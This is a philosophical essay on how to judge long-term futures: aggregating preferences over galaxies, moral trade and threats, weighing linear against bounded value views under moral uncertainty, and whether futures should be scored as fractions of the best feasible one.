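Malicious preferences are the easiest to exclude, but external preferences need not be malicious. The wish that nobody own slaves and the wish that nobody commit blasphemy are both external. If we exclude both, the abolitionist's wish counts for no more than the wish of someone who objects to blasphemy. A defender could reply that the slaves' own wish for freedom still counts, but this holds only if they have that wish. The economist James Mirrlees, another contributor to the collection, suggests ignoring some effects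 on a person who "could just decide not to be unhappy" about what someone else reads. That might work for Prude, but a believer who thinks her neighbours are risking damnation can't just decide not to mind.

### A hundred claims on every galaxy

Suppose instead that we count every wish that isn't malicious. A hundred groups of equal size each want all 20 billion reachable galaxies for a different purpose. One wants to fill them with shrines to its god, and another with a particular kind of bliss. No galaxy can serve two purposes. Each group's preferences are linear, so its satisfaction equals its share of the galaxies, with extinction counted as zero.

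If the hundred groups split the galaxies equally, each achieves 1% of its ideal and can call the future a nearly total loss. But their satisfaction adds up to 100 × 0.01 = 1. No feasible future does better on this combined standard, because the groups' shares can't add up to more than 1.

The total would also be 1 if one group received every galaxy. If we multiplied the groups' scores instead, or looked only at the least satisfied group, the equal split would be the single best division. An equal split is therefore as good as possible under all three ways of combining the scores, even though the resulting future is poor by each group's own standard.

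Each group would also give up its 1% for a 2% chance of getting every galaxy, even if the other 98% meant extinction. But no gamble could offer this to all hundred groups, because their chances would add up to 200%. So all of them can correctly give the future a very low score even though there is no gamble they would all prefer.

With preferences of other shapes, an equal split can be much better or much worse.

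| Satisfaction from a share s of the galaxies | Each group's score | Sum of scores | Highest feasible sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% is already enough for full satisfaction | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Square root of s | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| s (linear) | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| s² | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives an example of the last kind, an agent who thinks that doubling the size of a happy brain makes it four times as valuable. Drawing lots for all the galaxies would give each group with values like these a hundred times as much satisfaction, in expectation, as splitting them. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

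A defender of the narrow-target view could answer that if one of the hundred groups is right about what is valuable, a future that gives it 1% of the galaxies loses 99% of the possible value. Someone who judges futures only by preferences can't agree, because they treat all hundred purposes alike.

### How trade could satisfy both sides

Most groups don't want everything in this way, which leaves room for what philosophers call moral trade, where people with different values make exchanges that each side thinks make the world better. Forethought compares this to a millionaire who wants to own every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He has a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he could acquire most of the coins because most of their owners would rather have his money.

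Forethought describes a society where most people would be content with common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians could fill all the other reachable galaxies with whatever they think is best. Suppose the utilitarians control only 1% of the galaxies at first. The majority has little use for most of the rest, so the utilitarians might buy them with resources near Earth, or with help that arrives sooner. The utilitarians would then achieve all but one part in 20 billion of their ideal, up from 1%, and the majority would still have nearly everything it wanted.

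Giving different galaxies to groups with different preferences works only if the majority doesn't mind what happens in other galaxies. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which environmentalists keep the Earth and utilitarians settle distant galaxies.

Trade can also help groups that want different things for the same place. In Tomasik's example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to eliminate most of them because the animals suffer. If they fight, and each side has an even chance of an outcome it values at 100 or one it values at 0, the expected value for each is 50. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Robots and painless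 simulations could replace some of the rest. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this compromise at about 60.

Two groups might even benefit from the same use of resources. Forethought suggests that hedonists and objective-list theorists who care mainly about wisdom could create beings who are both blissful and wise. If each side considered such beings 80% as good as its own ideal, filling every galaxy with them would give each side 80% of the value of its ideal future, while dividing the galaxies equally would give each 50%.

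These bargains favour the powerful. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, they would expect 80 from a fight, so they would refuse a deal worth 60. Tomasik accepts that compromise works this way, though he says we may not like it. Animals can't bargain, so they benefit only if someone who can bargain cares about them.

The number of people who hold power also matters. Suppose 1% of people hold an unusual view, and with 1% of the resources they could achieve 60% of their ideal by trading. If a single ruler chosen at random controlled everything, these people would have a 1% chance of achieving their whole ideal and would otherwise probably get nothing. Their expected satisfaction would fall from 60% to about 1%.

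### When trade fails

If two groups want the same resources for different purposes and their preferences are linear, neither can offer the other anything it values more than what it would have to give up in return. Forethought adds that similar values can make trade harder. Two people who want to worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer someone who mainly cares about the environment.

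As people get richer, many could turn to goods they value linearly, where each extra unit matters as much as the last, and so compete with the utilitarians for resources. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, such people would make up about ten in N of those with roughly linear preferences. If N were 1,000, they would be only one in a hundred of the people competing for the distant galaxies. The earlier trade worked because the majority didn't want those galaxies. If most people came to want them, for themselves or for their own ideals, the utilitarians might be left with about their original 1%.

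Strict prohibitions cause a different problem. Someone who wants people to leave the rest of space alone might care about each galaxy separately, and then the utilitarians could partly satisfy her by leaving a third of them empty. But if she thinks that even one settled galaxy ruins the future, she has no reason to accept anything short of a complete ban.

Some people also refuse to put a price on what they hold sacred. Tomasik reports that offering people money for a sacred value seems to make them less willing to compromise, though they are more willing to trade one sacred value for another. If the majority can outlaw what it dislikes, a minority may never get the chance to bargain for the majority's consent.

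A threat can leave its target worse off than if the two parties had never met. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless he hands over resources. If he refuses, the animals may suffer, and if he gives in, she uses the resources for something he considers worthless. If she offered a trade instead, he could turn it down and be no worse off.

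Carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of a future's value. Suppose 1% of resources go into carrying out threats, and each unit does 60 times as much harm as a well-spent unit does good. Even if all other resources were used perfectly, the future would be worth only 0.99 − 0.01 × 60 = 0.39 times as much as a perfect one. Forethought finds very little public writing on how to prevent this, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely. If people could prevent threats, Forethought thinks trade would lead to a mostly-great future on all but linear views. Many of the other views would require only a small fraction of all resources.

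Distance could make agreements hard to enforce. Tomasik imagines representatives of different galaxies meeting at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light-years across. The most distant galaxies would need 55 million years to send their representatives and another 55 million to learn the result. He suggests dividing the universe before the first spacecraft leave, or keeping a mix of factions in every galaxy so they can watch one another.

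### Beings designed to be content

A society could also raise its average preference satisfaction by creating beings who want very little. Suppose 100 billion people get, on average, 70% of what they want. They then create 900 billion beings whose only wish is for their sun to keep shining, which it does. Average satisfaction rises to 97% (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.97), although the original people get no more of what they want than before.

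We could count frustrated wishes against a future and give no credit for satisfied ones, including wishes created just to be satisfied. The new beings would then add nothing, but extinction would be as good as a world where everyone gets everything they want. Counting only shortfalls in welfare has the same drawback.

Engineers could also change the wishes of people who already exist. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a pill that would replace a man's desires and attachments and raise his lifetime well-being. Without it, he would still have a very happy life with his family, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. If we go by his current preferences, he can refuse the pill because he loves those people and activities and doesn't want to stop.

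This reply doesn't help with a digital servant designed to enjoy its work, because the servant never had other wishes for its makers to override. Harsanyi's correction doesn't help either, since the servant could know all the facts, reason perfectly and still want to serve. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that owning a being with moral status might be wrong even if it enjoys its life and wants to do its work. Sen and Williams similarly write that a person under a severely oppressive regime may not have the courage to desire freedom. That person might want freedom after reflecting in safer conditions, but the servant might not.

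Designing people to be content could even seem to resolve the conflict between the hundred groups. Suppose each group raised children who wanted only the galaxies their own group already had. Within a generation, everyone would be fully satisfied with 1%. But the parents had wanted the other 99% too, and they could reasonably say that nobody had satisfied that wish. The rule of giving people what they want doesn't specify whether the wish still counts after their deaths.

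## How should disagreement about the standard affect our choices?

Trade can help when different people hold different standards, but one person can also be unsure which standard is right. Suppose Maria prefers a guaranteed common-sense utopia to the gamble and knows that many people would agree, but thinks the linear view might be right. She has to decide how confident to be in that view, and then how much weight to give it in her choices. The second question is harder, because even a view she considers very unlikely could determine what she should do if the stakes are far higher under that view.

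### Whether disagreement should lower confidence

Philosophers who study disagreement usually start with peers, people who are equally well informed and equally good at reasoning about the question. In an example by David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Neither has reason to think the other made the mistake, so both should become less confident. Philosophers with conciliatory views think peers who disagree should generally respond this way. Those with steadfast views think someone who reasoned well from the evidence can sometimes keep her belief.

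The friends can compare how often each has been right before, but nobody has a track record of judging the value of galaxies. Adam Elga argues that opponents in disputes like the one over abortion usually disagree about so many related questions that they have little reason to regard one another as peers. A totalist and an easygoing person may similarly disagree about separability and how far to trust intuitions, so each may think the other is a poor judge. But anyone could use this reasoning to dismiss every critic, which is a reason to use it sparingly.

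The number of people who reject a view matters less than how they came to reject it. Suppose Maria starts with even odds on the linear view and then learns that ten philosophers reject it, each of whom has a 60% chance of being right about such questions. If they reached their opinions independently, her confidence should fall to about 2%. If all ten adopted their teacher's opinion, it should fall only to 40%. Since people face pressure to conform, as Forethought points out, some of today's moral agreement may not come from independent judgments.

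Moorhouse and MacAskill already share the common intuition in favour of the guaranteed utopia, so learning that another thousand people have it gives them little evidence about whether their arguments against it are sound. A philosopher who has studied those arguments and still rejects them should trouble them more. People with easygoing views have the same kind of reason to take defenders of narrow-target views seriously.

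If value depends on what Maria herself would care about after reflection, other people's opinions are less direct evidence. They help her predict her own conclusions only if those people are enough like her. On any of these accounts, widespread rejection of the linear view could make her much less confident in it, but would hardly justify ruling it out.

### Why the views need a common scale

Maria could act on whichever theory she finds most plausible. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that this policy can lead to a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory she has any confidence in. Suppose she slightly favours one theory on Monday and another on Tuesday. Each day she makes a choice that gains 1 point on her current favourite and loses 10 on the other. By Tuesday evening she has lost a net 9 points on each theory.

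She could instead average the views, weighting each by her confidence in it. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with invented numbers, giving each of three utilitarian views a one-third chance of being right. The first is linear, the second limits both how good and how bad a future can be, and the third limits only how good it can be.

| Future | Linear | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
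|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Common-sense utopia would be mostly-great on the combined view, even though Maria gives the linear view a one-third chance of being right. Its average value is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53.

However, this calculation assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three views, and nothing in the views supports that assumption. Each view ranks gambles, and multiplying all of its numbers by a thousand doesn't change the ranking. If we multiply only the linear view's numbers, the average value of the best future rises to 334, while that of common-sense utopia is still below 1. Common-sense utopia is then worth less than 0.2% of the best future.

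Maria therefore needs a way to compare what is at stake on different views. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that she should use the same scale for all her decisions. If she reset it for each new set of options, she could end up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Two options on four scales

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply several scales to a choice between these options:

| Option | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
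|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

If we treat eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst, the safety-focused option is worth 0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.53, or about 0.53, on the first scale. The average value of dystopia is about −3,334, so the upside-focused option is worth 0.7 − 333.4, or about −333, which is far worse than extinction.

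Nearly all of that loss comes from the view with only an upper limit. The linear view strongly favours the upside-focused option, by 0.6 to 0.05, and the view with both upper and lower limits mildly favours the safety-focused option, by 0.77 to 0.6.

The same arithmetic gives very different results if the views agree about some other difference in value. In this table, extinction is always worth 0, and the numbers are comparable only within a row.

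| What the three views agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| The gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| The gap between the worst future and the best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Pairwise judgements (explained below) | 167 | 1,667 |

The pairwise method compares two views using something they seem to have in common. The linear view and the view bounded only above both count bads without limit, and they agree about every choice that involves only bads. Moorhouse and MacAskill infer that the worst future is equally bad on both. Its value is −1 on the linear view and −10,000 on the other, so one unit on the linear view must equal 10,000 units on the other. The two bounded views agree about every choice among good futures, so the best future is equally good on both.

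On the resulting scale, the best feasible future is worth 10,000 on the linear view and 1 on each of the two bounded views. Common-sense utopia is worth 1 on the linear view and 0.8 on the bounded views. So common-sense utopia is worth no less on the linear view than on the other two, but futures better than it can be worth far more.

The inference is questionable. Two people could agree about every choice among harms even if one thought all harms mattered half as much as the other did. The factor of 10,000 also comes directly from the number Moorhouse and MacAskill made up for the worst future on the third view. If they had chosen −100, the linear view would count for only a hundredth as much.

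They also consider variance scaling, which adjusts the values each view assigns to the possible futures so that the standard deviation is the same for every view. The main argument for this method is that no view then has more at stake in general than any other. On their assumptions, it makes the safety-focused option slightly more attractive than the other.

That result depends on how likely each kind of future is to begin with. The upside-focused option comes out ahead if the four kinds in the example are equally likely, but the safety-focused option does if dystopia has a probability of 1% and the others 33% each. Making dystopia less likely reduces the spread of values on the view that is bounded only above, so that view's −10,000 shrinks less when we rescale its values. Gustafsson argues that variance scaling has the same problem he finds with following a favourite theory.

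Some philosophers doubt that we can compare rival theories such as Kantianism and utilitarianism at all. *Intertheoretic value comparison* argues only that some groups of theories share principles strong enough to support a comparison. The pairwise method relies on a similar assumption. But Côté (2023), in *There is no such thing as expected moral choice worthiness*, argues from minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is that any method of deciding under moral uncertainty must produce pathological results. If so, a strange result isn't enough to reject a method, since every alternative has strange results too.

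### What a bigger universe should change

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first three scales in the table with an argument from the history of astronomy. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone at the time might have been weighing a linear view against a bounded one, and assumed that the gap between extinction and the best future was the same on both.

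On the linear view, the news made the best possible future over a billion times better. To keep the gap at 1, she would have to divide all the linear view's values by over a billion. The view would then have less than a billionth of its earlier influence on her decision about a choice that affected a single town, even though the effects on the town were the same. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this absurd, since finding out that the universe is bigger shouldn't make unbounded views irrelevant.

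The argument against fixing the scale by the best or worst feasible future is persuasive. But it doesn't show how much more the linear view should count, and a scale based on the value of one happy life would also pass the test.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that, on the most plausible methods of comparing theories, more is at stake between extinction and the best future on the linear view than on either bounded view. Variance scaling has this effect if the best futures are rare, because nearly all the other good futures then have values close to zero on the linear view, and the best one is many standard deviations away. Linear views should therefore have more influence, at least when every option is better than extinction, and in this sense the fairest methods are "themselves fussy". They also say that comparisons between theories are too difficult to support strong conclusions.

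This claim is about decisions, and it doesn't make the linear view more likely to be true. Maria could be 90% confident that common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 and still have reason to choose as if it were worth almost nothing. But she would mislead the people living there if she told them that their world was probably a tiny fraction as good as it could have been.

### When an unlikely view decides everything

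If the stakes can make up for a lack of confidence, we might end up basing our decisions on a view that almost everybody rejects. The table shows the combined value of common-sense utopia for someone with various levels of confidence in the linear view, who splits their remaining confidence equally between the two bounded views.

| Confidence in the linear view | If the views agree on the gap between extinction and the best | On the pairwise scale |
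|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.53 | 0.0003 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.0008 |
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.008 |
| 0.01% | 0.80 | 0.40 |

On the pairwise scale, common-sense utopia is no longer mostly-great, even if Maria is 99.99% confident in views on which its value is 0.8. A critic could fairly object that whether the standard is idiosyncratic then hardly matters, because the linear view would still determine most of Maria's choices even if surveys and arguments persuaded her that it was almost certainly false.

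Philosophers call this kind of domination fanaticism, and *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) has a chapter on it. Nonlinear views can dominate too. If Maria uses the first scale and divides her confidence equally between the linear view and the view with both limits, she will prefer the upside-focused option by 0.60 to 0.41. Giving the third view a one-in-5,000 chance is enough to reverse her preference. That view is easygoing about common-sense utopia, but it dominates because the worst future is so terrible by its standard.

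Carl Shulman, who has written widely on the risks of advanced AI, argues that most people have reason to oppose any form of utilitarianism gaining absolute power, partly because some forms would lead to playing double or nothing with the universe until its destruction was certain. This is a reason to worry about linear views in particular. Suppose each round has a 51% chance of doubling the universe's value and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Every round raises the expected value by 2%, so on a linear view it is always better to play again. After ten rounds, there is about a 0.12% chance that anything is left.

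Shulman objects to giving one theory control over everybody. Maria could accept his objection and still let the linear view influence how she spends her own money or career.

She could also limit the linear view's influence by imagining a bargain. In *Moral Trade, Impact Distributions and Large Worlds*, Larks (2024) describes negotiators for different moral theories who make a deal before learning anything about the world or how powerful any particular person will be. One negotiator represents a theory on which people should above all avoid lying and stealing, and the other represents a theory that adds up welfare. On one assumption about how unequal people's influence is, the least influential 75% of people account for 75% of what the first negotiator cares about but only about 38% of what the second does. Both negotiators could gain if ordinary people followed the moral rules and leaders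 maximised welfare.

Universes also vary in size. The negotiator for the welfare theory would trade influence in small universes for more influence in large ones, and might even give up every finite universe for control of the infinite ones. Larks concludes that theories that add up welfare should have less influence on us once we learn that we can affect only a finite and rather small world. In a note to their essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that on this approach linear views should have very little influence on what we do in our world.

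The bargain gives linear views more influence in a larger universe, so it fits the lesson that Moorhouse and MacAskill draw from the 1920s. But nobody actually made this bargain, and it isn't obvious why Maria should keep to it. Someone who thinks the linear view is probably true might see no reason to ignore it because it would have mattered more in another universe.

### How priorities change

Uncertainty about the standard can reduce the advantage of working on better futures without removing it. In the earlier comparison, if the future was on course to be 10% as good as the best possible future, perfecting it was worth 36 times as much as guaranteeing survival. If it was on course to be 80% as good, perfecting it was worth no more than guaranteeing survival.

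Someone who considers these valuations equally likely, and thinks the same amount is at stake on both, should value perfecting the future about five times as much as guaranteeing survival. If she gives the harsher valuation only a 10% chance, the ratio falls to about 1.5. If she also thinks ten times as much is at stake on the harsher valuation, the ratio returns to about five. How she chooses to compare the stakes across the valuations can therefore matter as much as her confidence in each.

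Some decisions depend much less on the scale. Setting aside a small share of the galaxies for easygoing views would achieve nearly all the value possible on many of them, while losing very little value on a linear view. Maria could therefore follow Forethought's recommendation to do this without deciding on which view more is at stake.

### If value is fragile

In the discussion below *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, Shulman objects to another way fussy views might guide our priorities, which is that there seems to be a great deal to gain if the value of the future is the product of many factors. After almost any improvement, people would still get many of the other factors wrong, and the future would still be an extreme failure.

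Shulman's example is an intervention that makes the future ten times as good, raising its value from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the best possible. That gain is tiny compared with reaching the best future in a world where success is fairly easy. In such a world, better knowledge, greater wealth and improved bargaining lead people to get things right. He concludes that we should focus on protecting such a success from disruption, for instance by preventing a permanent dictatorship with bizarre aims.

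Suppose we think the two kinds of world are equally likely. The tenfold improvement in the fragile world is worth 0.5 × 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the other world, a one-percentage-point reduction in the chance of a disaster that would destroy all the value is worth 0.5 × 0.01, which is about 11 million times as much.

MacAskill accepts the objection if there are a hundred factors but thinks it may fail if there are five. If every factor is at 0.5, raising one of five to 1 increases the future's value from about 0.03 to 0.06, while raising one of a hundred to 1 adds less than 10⁻³⁰. He suggests that we might have the most impact if value is the product of only a few factors.

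We could also focus on worlds where society has got everything right except one thing, and try to correct that. If four factors are at 1 and the fifth is at 0.1, correcting the fifth raises the value of the future from 0.1 to 1. MacAskill's other suggestion is to improve all the factors together. Raising five factors from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the future about two and a half times as good. Moorhouse adds that making the factors more correlated could be a form of the protection Shulman recommends.

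MacAskill also distinguishes two reasons why a great future might be easy to reach. One is that people will come to hold the right moral view and act on it. He thinks Shulman's argument works in that case, because we are comparing worlds by a single moral standard and can gain more in worlds where people are likely to meet it.

The other possible reason is that the right moral view is easygoing. MacAskill thinks the argument fails here because it compares success on one moral view with failure on another. He writes that it would be "a big mistake" to treat the step from 0% to 100% as equally valuable on both views, and that doing so seems natural only because of the notation. On the pairwise scale from the earlier example, a gain of one ten-thousandth of the best future's value on the linear view matters as much as the whole difference between extinction and the best future on a bounded view.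 So this reply is only as strong as the case for giving linear views such high stakes.

Forethought makes an argument similar to Shulman's about people who expect no agreement after reflection. Someone with a billionth of the world's power might expect the future to have a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if she controlled everything. If she spent her life seeking power and increased her share a hundredfold, the future would have only about a millionth of the value it would have under her full control.

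Suppose instead that many humans, aliens and AIs would come to agree about what is good and act on it, that humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and that the future is worth 10% of the best if we survive. She could then do about as much good by raising the chance of survival by one part in a hundred thousand, or the value of the future by one part in a million. MacAskill thinks a person who devoted her life to either goal could do better than this. That is a bold estimate, and the argument that she should work towards a future many could share rather than seek power for herself depends heavily on it.

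## Should a future be judged by what it contains or by what it falls short of?

The comparisons between priorities all measure futures against the best feasible one. Someone could accept every moral premise behind these comparisons and still object to that measure. Suppose the people of common-sense utopia learn that they could reach twice as many galaxies as they had thought. On a linear view, their world's estimated share of the best feasible value halves, though nobody has become sadder, poorer or less free. A score that can halve while every life stays the same seems a poor guide to how good the world is.

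The score has fallen only because the benchmark has risen. This is a serious fault if it leads people to choose worse futures, but if it only makes good futures sound bad, we just need to describe them better.

### The missing mood

An example shows the "missing mood" that Moorhouse concedes in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. On a linear view, a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best could consist of 200,000 galaxies, all used perfectly, or of 20 billion galaxies full of lives barely worth living. We can't tell from the fraction alone which of these we would get.

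Measuring futures by their distance from the present would restore some of the mood. The table does this for four futures with invented values.

| Future | Fraction of the best | Points above the present |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | −25 |
| The present world, continued | 0.02 | 0 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.1 | 100 |
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1,225 |

The two columns of numbers support the same choices, even though common-sense utopia looks like a failure in the first and a great success in the second. A coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is worth 0.5 on one scale and 600 on the other, and on both it is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. The scales differ only in where they put zero and how large a unit is, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Someone who would refuse the coin toss disagrees with the values in the table, and changing the scale won't settle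 that disagreement.

MacAskill writes that the step from today's world to common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the step from there to the best futures. In the table, the first step is 0.08 and the second is 0.9. But the first step could include the end of war, poverty and most disease, and so could still be the greatest improvement in history. The dispute over whether to call common-sense utopia a triumph or a small fraction of what is possible is therefore largely about words. The choice of words could still do harm if it made people careless with a world that was going well.

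### A benchmark that moves

A relative measure can mislead people about choices if the benchmark changes with what they do. Suppose a government permanently destroyed humanity's only means of leaving the solar system. Common-sense utopia would then score far higher relative to the best future still available, even though the only change was the loss of something better. But an invention that doubled the value of every possible future would leave every score unchanged.

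Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid both results by using a fixed benchmark, the best feasible future as defined from a standpoint much better informed than ours, which stays the same whatever we go on to do. The invention then raises a future's value from 0.1 to 0.2, and destroying the spacecraft doesn't improve anyone's score. But nobody knows the benchmark's true value, so any fraction is an estimate that could change as we learn more about galaxies or minds.

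Another way to reduce the dependence on an unknown maximum is to describe concrete worlds. Soares (2022), in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, does this for nearly all of his scale. Nate Soares, who works on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted to compare how the future would go with and without superintelligent machines. Rob Bensinger, who helped write the essay, asked him to sort the outcomes into these categories:

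| Category | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with splendid human civilisations |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as filling it with lives like that of a typical, fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
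| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

Only the top category, Strong Utopia, is defined as a fraction of the maximum. If the best future turned out to be ten times as good as Soares had thought, a world that had seemed to reach 96% of it would no longer count as Strong Utopia, but a universe full of lives like those of happy people in 2022 would still count as Pretty Good.

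Even with these concrete benchmarks, a totalist would have to put common-sense utopia in Conscious Meh, because a single solar system of wonderful lives has far less total welfare than a reachable universe of fairly happy ones. That label is hardly more favorable than "a small fraction". Someone who thinks that extra galaxies add little could put it in Weak Utopia or higher. One reader who couldn't fill in the scale without knowing what Soares meant by value was told to use their own idea of what is good. The verdict on common-sense utopia therefore still depends on the reader's moral view.

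### What the fraction is for

To set priorities, MacAskill needs to estimate how much better a future could have been, and a description of everything good in it doesn't show that. In a supplement written with Philip Trammell, he approximates the expected value of the long-term future as S × F, where S is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century and F is the expected value of the future if it does. He puts S at 80% and F at 10%, so perfecting the surviving futures would do 36 times as much good as guaranteeing survival, the ratio given earlier. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk of the near-total loss.

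Nobody can raise either survival (S) or F all the way to its maximum, and the ratio is partly a result of F being 90 percentage points short and S only 20. If we compare one extra percentage point of each, the ratio falls to 8, because the point of S adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 and the point of F adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008.

| S | F | Ratio for solving each problem completely | Ratio for one percentage point |
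|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 | 8 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 | 19 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 | 99 |

Even the smaller ratios depend on the maximum, since one point of F is a hundredth of the value of the best feasible future. But we can avoid using the maximum by measuring improvements relative to the value the surviving futures would otherwise have had. When S is 80%, an extra percentage point of survival is worth as much as making those futures 1.25% better (0.01/0.8 = 0.0125). This is true whether they have 80% of the best possible value or a millionth of it. Someone who dislikes the fraction can therefore compare preventing pandemics with improving long-term institutions without knowing what the best future is like.

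The fraction adds an upper limit on improvement. If the surviving futures are already worth 80% of the best, they can become at most a quarter better, whereas if they are worth 10%, they could become ten times as good. A large gap leaves room for a very valuable project, but doesn't show that anyone has one. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against giving priority to better futures.

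MacAskill's own evidence about neglect illustrates the difficulty. Using the US government's figure of about $10 million per life, he and Trammell calculate that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. Hardly anyone would pay much to ensure that people put distant star systems to good use. This indifference makes the second problem more neglected, but MacAskill and Trammell admit that it may also make the problem harder to solve, because reformers would first have to persuade people to care.

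They offer some grounds for hope. A decade ago they doubted that anyone could do much about the risk of an AI takeover, and they think years of research and new organisations have since proved them wrong. This is encouraging, though the precedents people remember are likely to be fields that succeeded.

### The futures that survival would bring

The simple product can also exaggerate the value of survival, because the worlds that need saving may differ from the average. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best, while a badly run one has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The average risk is 20% and the average future is worth 10%, as before. But if we learn that we have just prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that our world is badly run, and the expected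 value of its future is only 1.9% of the best. An extra percentage point of survival is then worth only about a fifth of the value given by the simple product.

The numbers are made up, and MacAskill and Trammell mention a consideration that points the other way. If the same hardware can support far more intelligence than we expect, an AI takeover is more likely, but so is a future in which each computer supports far more value. Still, the argument depends on what the saved world would be like, so looking at what a future contains does change the priority here. Knowing only that a future is worth 1% would not help much, because on a linear view the badly run world could be miserable in places and dull in most others, or it could contain 200 million perfect galaxies.

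What would happen without us matters too. MacAskill and Trammell think there is perhaps an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. Suppose that humanity's expected future is worth 0.1, the best is worth 1, and aliens would create 0.05 after our extinction. Humanity's survival then adds 0.05, and the most it could add is 0.95, so the expected future falls from 10% to about 5% of the best difference we could make. As with the extra galaxies, learning this changes nobody's life, but this time it should affect decisions, because it halves the value of preventing extinction.

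### Good enough

A critic could reject both scales and say that a future succeeds once it is good enough. This is hard to believe if it means that nothing above the threshold adds value. If common-sense utopia just passed the threshold and a doctor there cured everyone's headaches, her cure would, on this view, make the world no better. And if all futures below the threshold are equally bad, a world that just misses it is as bad as extinction.

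In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes a more plausible version, held by someone for whom a future is great if their own part of it is as they want and the rest avoids anything morally repugnant. He considers this coherent, and although he thinks such views may be less tenable than they first appear, he doesn't think they are "totally doomed". The view differs in substance and isn't just a more cheerful description of the same values, because a person who held it might think that common-sense utopia was already close to the best, and would then refuse the coin toss that a totalist would accept.

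The threshold could instead apply to acts. The philosopher Michael Slote defended satisficing consequentialism, on which an act can be right if its results are good enough, even when the agent could have achieved better ones. Slote could agree that common-sense utopia has a tenth of the possible value and still say that the people who created it did nothing wrong, so his view doesn't conflict with the narrow-target view. But it could change what a society does, because the people of common-sense utopia wouldn't have to give up their comfort to reach something better.

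The philosopher Philip Pettit replied to Slote in a joint symposium, *Satisficing consequentialism* (Pettit and Slote 1984). According to its abstract, there can be good reasons to settle for less than the best, but it is irrational to do so without one. The effort or risk of looking for something better could be such a reason. For example, a society might leave its institutions alone because any experiment could wreck them. But someone who wanted the best possible results would also stop experimenting if the risks were too high, so this kind of reason doesn't require a threshold.

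Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, raises a different problem. He argues that each of several versions of the view permits people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose a civilisation is on course for a future worth 0.9, and anything above 0.5 is good enough. A simple satisficing view permits a ruler to hold the future down to 0.6, even if doing so takes effort and benefits nobody. Some defenders reply that people may fall short of the best only to spare themselves a sacrifice, but Bradley argues that this doesn't solve the problem.

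*When Enough Is Not Enough* instead proposes that the good we do must be large enough in proportion to the burden we bear. This fits the view that a generation shouldn't have to ruin itself for a slight improvement in the far future. But we would have to measure the good in absolute terms. If we measured it as a share of a universe of 20 billion galaxies, saving a million lives would count for almost nothing, and people could excuse themselves from nearly any effort.

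### Improving the present or aiming at the best

Rafael, a reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, would rather make steady improvements than aim at a narrow target. As an alternative to Moorhouse and MacAskill's island, he thinks of society as a ship drifting through better and worse regions of the sea, and suggests improving the ship so that it reliably drifts towards better regions. He points out that even by the series' account, people who aim for the island will probably miss it.

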